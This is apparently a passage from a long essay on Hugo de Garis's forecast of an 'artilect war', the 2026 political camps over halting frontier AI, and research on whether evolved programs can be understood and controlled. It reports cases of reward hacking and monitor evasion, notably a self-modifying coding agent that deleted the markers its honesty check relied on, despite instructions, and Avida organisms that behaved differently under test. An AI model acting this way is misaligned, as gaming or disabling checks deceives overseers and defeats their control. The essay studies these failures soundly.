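De Garis spent about a year trying to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects. Singer replied that he could not decide whether de Garis's ideas were those of a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". A mid-2000s student project at Stanford University contrasts de Garis with mainstream researchers such as Stuart Russell, who expected useful household robots. Russell has since become one of the best-known scientists to warn that people could lose control of AI. De Garis's later antisemitic writings have damaged his standing.

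Some researchers dismissed the idea of a machine takeover. Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, was surprised that well-educated people took it seriously and set out to explain why it was "silly". *Just an Artifact* cites de Garis's 1990 essay as an example of such fears spreading from fiction into scientific writing. A related paper, *Just Another Artifact*, describes exaggerated fears and hopes about AI as a distraction from the real danger of careless or malicious misuse by the people in charge of the technology.

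These objections count against the second step of the forecast more than the later ones. People can fight over a danger that does not exist, as long as enough of them believe in it. In the artilect war, people kill one another with weapons they control, and *Just Another Artifact* treats that kind of danger as real. But if Malcolm's view had prevailed, there would be few Terrans and no war.

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, shared the fear that machines would come to dominate people, but argued that people should upgrade themselves to keep up. Surgeons implanted electronics in his arm in 1998 and 2002. De Garis's answer to the Cyborgs also applies to Warwick. Upgrading would protect those who did it only until the machine part outgrew the human part, and it would frighten everyone else. But de Garis assumed an upgrade so large that the human part hardly mattered. Modest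 implants that restore movement or speech are unlikely to provoke the same fear, and people might gradually get used to them.

One reader, who had written AI software for years, objected that a machine cannot fire a missile unless someone lets it. De Garis replied, as he had about kill switches, that a clever artilect could bribe someone. He could have given a simpler reply from his own account of the arms race, in which armies would give the machines weapons on purpose.

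The scholar of religion Robert Geraci reads *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compares popular writing about robots and AI with ancient Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. Both divide the world into opposing forces, treat present life as limited and unsatisfying, and promise a transformed world whose inhabitants have better bodies. De Garis himself called Cosmism a religion and hoped to be its prophet. His version is bleaker than most because the humans who create the new world may not live to share it.

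A prediction can resemble a religious story and still come true, but the resemblance is a reason to check whether the prediction rests on the argument or on the story, especially for the final battle. De Garis listed eight ways in which humanity might escape catastrophe and dismissed nearly all of them. He found one "definitely plausible", in which people get used to artilects, which then ignore humanity and leave the planet. He rejected it as a way out only because he thought responsible Terran leaders would never take the risk, but political leaders have accepted the risk of nuclear war for decades.

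The objection that troubled de Garis most came from a reader who asked what would happen if artilects developed too quickly for anyone to organise a war. De Garis agreed that this would make his forecast wrong. He defined the "climbing time" as the number of years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of its explosive growth. If the climbing time was under about five years, there would probably be no artilect war, but ten years might be enough for one. He expected the climbing time to last for decades and to begin no earlier than about 2030.

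### The camps in 2026

The dispute de Garis wanted to start is now under way in courts and legislatures. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals by members of the US Congress to regulate advanced AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow. None had become law by early December.

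The people who want to halt this work resemble the Terrans, but most want only a conditional halt. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. De Garis's Terrans would never accept such a condition because they do not believe anyone can meet it. Yudkowsky is closer to the Terrans. He once hoped to build a friendly AI himself, but in 2023 he argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down large AI training runs worldwide, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Such an attack would resemble a Terran first strike, but it would target computers rather than the people who believe in building them.

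True Cosmists are harder to find among the builders. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Company leaders more often say that AI will cure diseases and make people richer, or that a less careful competitor will build it if they do not. De Garis described these economic and military pressures well, but he expected industry leaders to calm the public by making their products "warm and fuzzy" and playing down how intelligent they might become. Instead, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have, much like de Garis, warned about the machines they are building, and in 2023 they signed a public statement that AI poses a risk of extinction.

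Some of them have also slowed down slightly. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. De Garis's choice between building artilects and never building them leaves out people who want to build them later or more carefully, though he would have said that delay only postpones the choice.

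The Cyborgs barely exist as a separate political force, and Elon Musk has ties to all three camps. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and founded an AI company. He had earlier started Neuralink, a brain-implant company, partly so that people could merge with AI. Others fit none of the camps. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think human and organisational change will set the pace.

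One of de Garis's smaller predictions, which may matter more, was that worried researchers would resign from the weapons laboratories, leaving a higher proportion of Cosmists among those who stayed. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people take his advice, the companies will lose some of the employees most likely to object from inside. But those who leave can warn the public more freely, as de Garis thought brain builders should.

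De Garis placed the war late in the century, so the fact that the dispute has not led to war by 2026 is no evidence against him. The speed of AI progress is a bigger problem for his forecast. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. If the climbing time began with ChatGPT in late 2022 and explosive growth follows in 2027 or 2028, it will have lasted five or six years, close to the minimum de Garis thought an artilect war would require. If the climbing time were shorter than that, he wrote, there might still be a war between people and artilects, which people would have no chance of winning.

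## Later evidence on whether evolved systems can be understood and controlled

De Garis's forecast depends on the claim that nobody can guarantee how an artilect will treat people. Nobody has evolved a mind on which to test this claim, but since the mid-1990s researchers have evolved many circuits and programs and learned how far they could understand and direct the results.

### A tone detector without a clock

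Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. Each component on his chip reacted within five billionths of a second, and one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasted 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task impossible.

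*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes using a genetic algorithm to configure a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64-cell FPGA. Each genome had 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, which set what the cells did and how they connected. Thompson scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for two input tones. An earlier score, which registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed because it did not reward small improvements.

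In each generation, 50 circuits each ran on the real chip for five seconds, so 5,000 generations took about two weeks. The best of the first random circuits put out 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes were gone.

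Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but began to make mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuits to another part of the chip, the best one scored about 7 percent worse. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

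### What later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later investigated how the circuit measured time. They found that it responds to how long the input stays high, which is 500 millionths of a second for the slow tone and 50 millionths for the fast one. The whole circuit settles into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second of the input going high. It stays there, with no apparent activity, until the input drops, yet the output is correct almost immediately afterwards.

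They looked for hidden activity in the power consumption and internal signals and built a detector for very short pulses, but found neither. A simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. Their best guess was that a small electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere on the chip.

Thompson and Layzell could explain most of the rest. When the input drops, one part of the circuit begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high, and two other parts turn the difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the paths between these parts and slightly alter the signals' timing. They also found that the input resets the entire circuit in every cycle, so the circuit is very unlikely to run well for months and then suddenly misbehave.

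That last finding counts against de Garis's view of evolved circuits as black boxes, because it rules out a particular kind of failure without a full explanation of the circuit. But experts needed a long investigation to establish this for 32 cells, and a single CAM-Brain module was far larger.

The unexplained charge has little bearing on a mind evolved in software. De Garis's modules ran on clocked digital logic, as ordinary programs do, so an experimenter could copy a module's exact state and replay it. A mind evolved this way might still be too large to understand, but it could not depend on an unknown property of one chip.

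Layzell got a different surprise when he tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a signal of a certain frequency. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that the circuit acted as a radio, passing the hum of a nearby computer to the measuring instrument. Layzell could explain this circuit, but it was not what he wanted.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, present 32 stories from the work of more than 50 researchers, including Ray. They chose the stories from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often evolution goes wrong. But they think the most common surprise is probably that a score rewards something other than what the experimenter intended.

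Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored creatures by how high they raised the block that started nearest the ground. Some now scored almost ten times better. Each of these was a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

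In another case, a team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the arcade game Q*bert. It scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous best of around 24,000. The player used a series of moves that triggered a bug, which kept the game from advancing after the first level and made it award points continuously. The game's original developers had not known about the bug.

Anyone who watched the creatures or the game could see what was wrong, so these cases partly support Ray's claim that people can check how well an evolved program performs without reading its code, as long as they look at more than the score.

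Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind Avida, tried to prevent digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster by monitoring them, but this failed. He was studying how the organisms cope with high mutation rates. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs, so the test did not detect their faster copying.

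He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment, but speeds still rose. Organisms could copy themselves faster if they performed certain tasks, and they now performed these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

Repeating the test ten times would catch nearly all such organisms, since only one in 1,024 would pass every time. But an organism that misbehaved 1 percent of the time would still have about a 90 percent chance of passing all ten tests. Ofria finally succeeded by monitoring organisms in the normal environment and removing any that would have copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

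Ofria's test deleted the fast copiers it detected, so the fast copiers that survived were those it missed. The organisms had no intention of deceiving him. People who tested evolved minds in a factory and bred from those that passed could produce the same result. Their rule for removing failures would also be harder to write, because kindness is much harder to measure than copying speed.

### Traits that evolution kept

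Some of the experiments collected by Lehman and colleagues bear on de Garis's fear that an evolving mind will not stay the same. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve, it fell to zero, because most mutations are harmful in the short run. Evolution can therefore favour stability, but in this case it preserved whatever copied well at the time. The effect disappeared when selection did not focus on short-term gains.

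A more encouraging result comes from Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes in which organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. Researchers let this trait evolve while it carried a small fitness penalty, then increased the penalty. Most populations soon lost the trait, but a few kept it every time the researchers repeated the second stage. In those populations, the genes for helping overlapped with genes the organism needed for its metabolism, so a mutation could rarely remove one without damaging the other.

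This suggests that a mind's concern for people might last longer if losing it also destroyed abilities the mind needed. But the protection worked against blind mutation, and an artilect that understood its own design might be able to separate its concern for people from those abilities. Nobody knows how to build a mind in which the two are linked.

### Language models in place of random mutation

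The experts at Los Alamos had doubted that Tierra would work, because random changes break most programs. Researchers can now have a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code, propose the changes instead. Many of its edits make sense, so programs written in ordinary programming languages can evolve. This weakens one of Ray's reassurances, that organisms which escaped onto a network probably could not keep evolving in ordinary code. They would, however, need access to a language model.

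Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent's own code was the genome. In each iteration, the system did the following:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examined records of its own test results and proposed an improvement to itself.
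3. It wrote the improvement into a copy of its code.
4. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent. In a separate run on exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gains from the first run largely held when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model. With that model, the best agent solved 59.5 percent of the software problems, while the original agent solved 19 percent.

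These agents did something like the self-experiments de Garis had imagined, but they could not change their language model or the rules for choosing parents and testing offspring. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a machine that could alter its own highest standards would keep them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), successors such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

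Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and limited network access, monitored the changes, and recorded every agent's ancestry. They found no sign of malicious behaviour, but warned that if the tests left out safety, repeated self-modification could worsen misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next. They also suggested including a part that the system cannot modify and that can halt the rest, much like the protected code in Lenat's Eurisko.

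### The agent that removed the evidence

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why the protected part matters. The agent's language model sometimes made up test results instead of using a tool to run the tests, and they tried to evolve agents that did this less. Each agent's code put special markers in its records whenever it used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating tool use.

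In a run of 150 iterations, one agent improved without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2 after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing even though the model still invented results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents, and found that such cheating was more frequent when the program was visible.

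The mistake was to put part of the check inside code that the agent could edit. People could still see what had happened, because the change was a few lines of readable Python. Evolved software of this kind is much easier to inspect than Thompson's circuit. But explaining why the agent made the change would require understanding the language model, whose workings are far harder to read.

Other recent projects have had the same trouble. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) follows 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to evolve programs. They ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months and published several papers from the results. The programs often exploited loopholes in the scoring, and one did so by redefining the "length" of a list. An AI critic looked for known loopholes before each run, but new ones still appeared. The mathematicians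 succeeded by starting a run, finding the loopholes that the programs exploited, correcting the scoring and starting again.

A single program that cheats can ruin a whole run, because its high score makes it the parent of many later programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reads each program and keeps suspected cheats from becoming parents. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the programs had to choose what a language model should keep in a limited memory. The evaluator did not check that they stayed within the limit, and some evolved programs exceeded it until the researchers added the check. The agents in *Evo-Bench* (2026) could search the web and might have looked up the answers to their tests. Some tasks required searching, so the researchers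 left web access on and had another AI system review everything the agents did.

These remedies restore much of people's control over direction, but only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable when the failure is a worthless piece of mathematics, because people can discard it and try again, but de Garis warned of a system whose failure might leave them no chance to do so.

### Core War with a language model

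In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI returned to Core War, the game from which Rasmussen had built VENUS. They had a language model write and mutate programs called warriors, which try to crash one another in a simulated memory, usually of 8,000 cells. A warrior scored more the longer it survived and the fewer rivals survived with it.

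They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people.

| Warriors | Share of the human programs |
|---|---|
| One written by the language model without evolution | Beats 1.7 percent |
| The best of eight such attempts, taken together | Beat 22.1 percent |
| All the evolved warriors, taken together | Beat or tie with 96.3 percent |
| One evolved warrior, on average | Beats or ties with 27.9 percent |

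Like Axelrod's strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each warrior had adapted to the opponent it had faced. Kumar and colleagues then ran the evolution in rounds, so that each new warrior had to defeat its predecessors. The warriors became better against programs written by humans, which they had never faced. Across 96 separate runs, their performance against those programs also grew more similar, although their code did not. The trend was weak and appeared only when the team compared many runs.

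Different starting points led towards similar behaviour, which is mildly good news for anyone who wants to predict what evolution will produce. Two programs can therefore look quite different and act much the same. Kumar and colleagues could predict a warrior's success moderately well from its code alone, accounting for about 46 percent of the variation, but predicting how often a program wins does not explain how it wins. The language model also wrote the explanatory comments in the warriors' code, so they may be false.

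Like Tierra, the experiment relied on a virtual machine for safety, and Kumar and colleagues state that the warriors cannot run outside it. The experiment cannot show whether this barrier would contain an evolved mind, because no warrior could look for a way around it.

The barrier also does not prevent the method from being used elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues suggest using it to discover real security flaws and defences, and Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* presents the project as a foundation for work on cybersecurity. Unlike a program confined to a virtual machine, an agent with real network access can issue commands that affect other people's computers without first having to escape.
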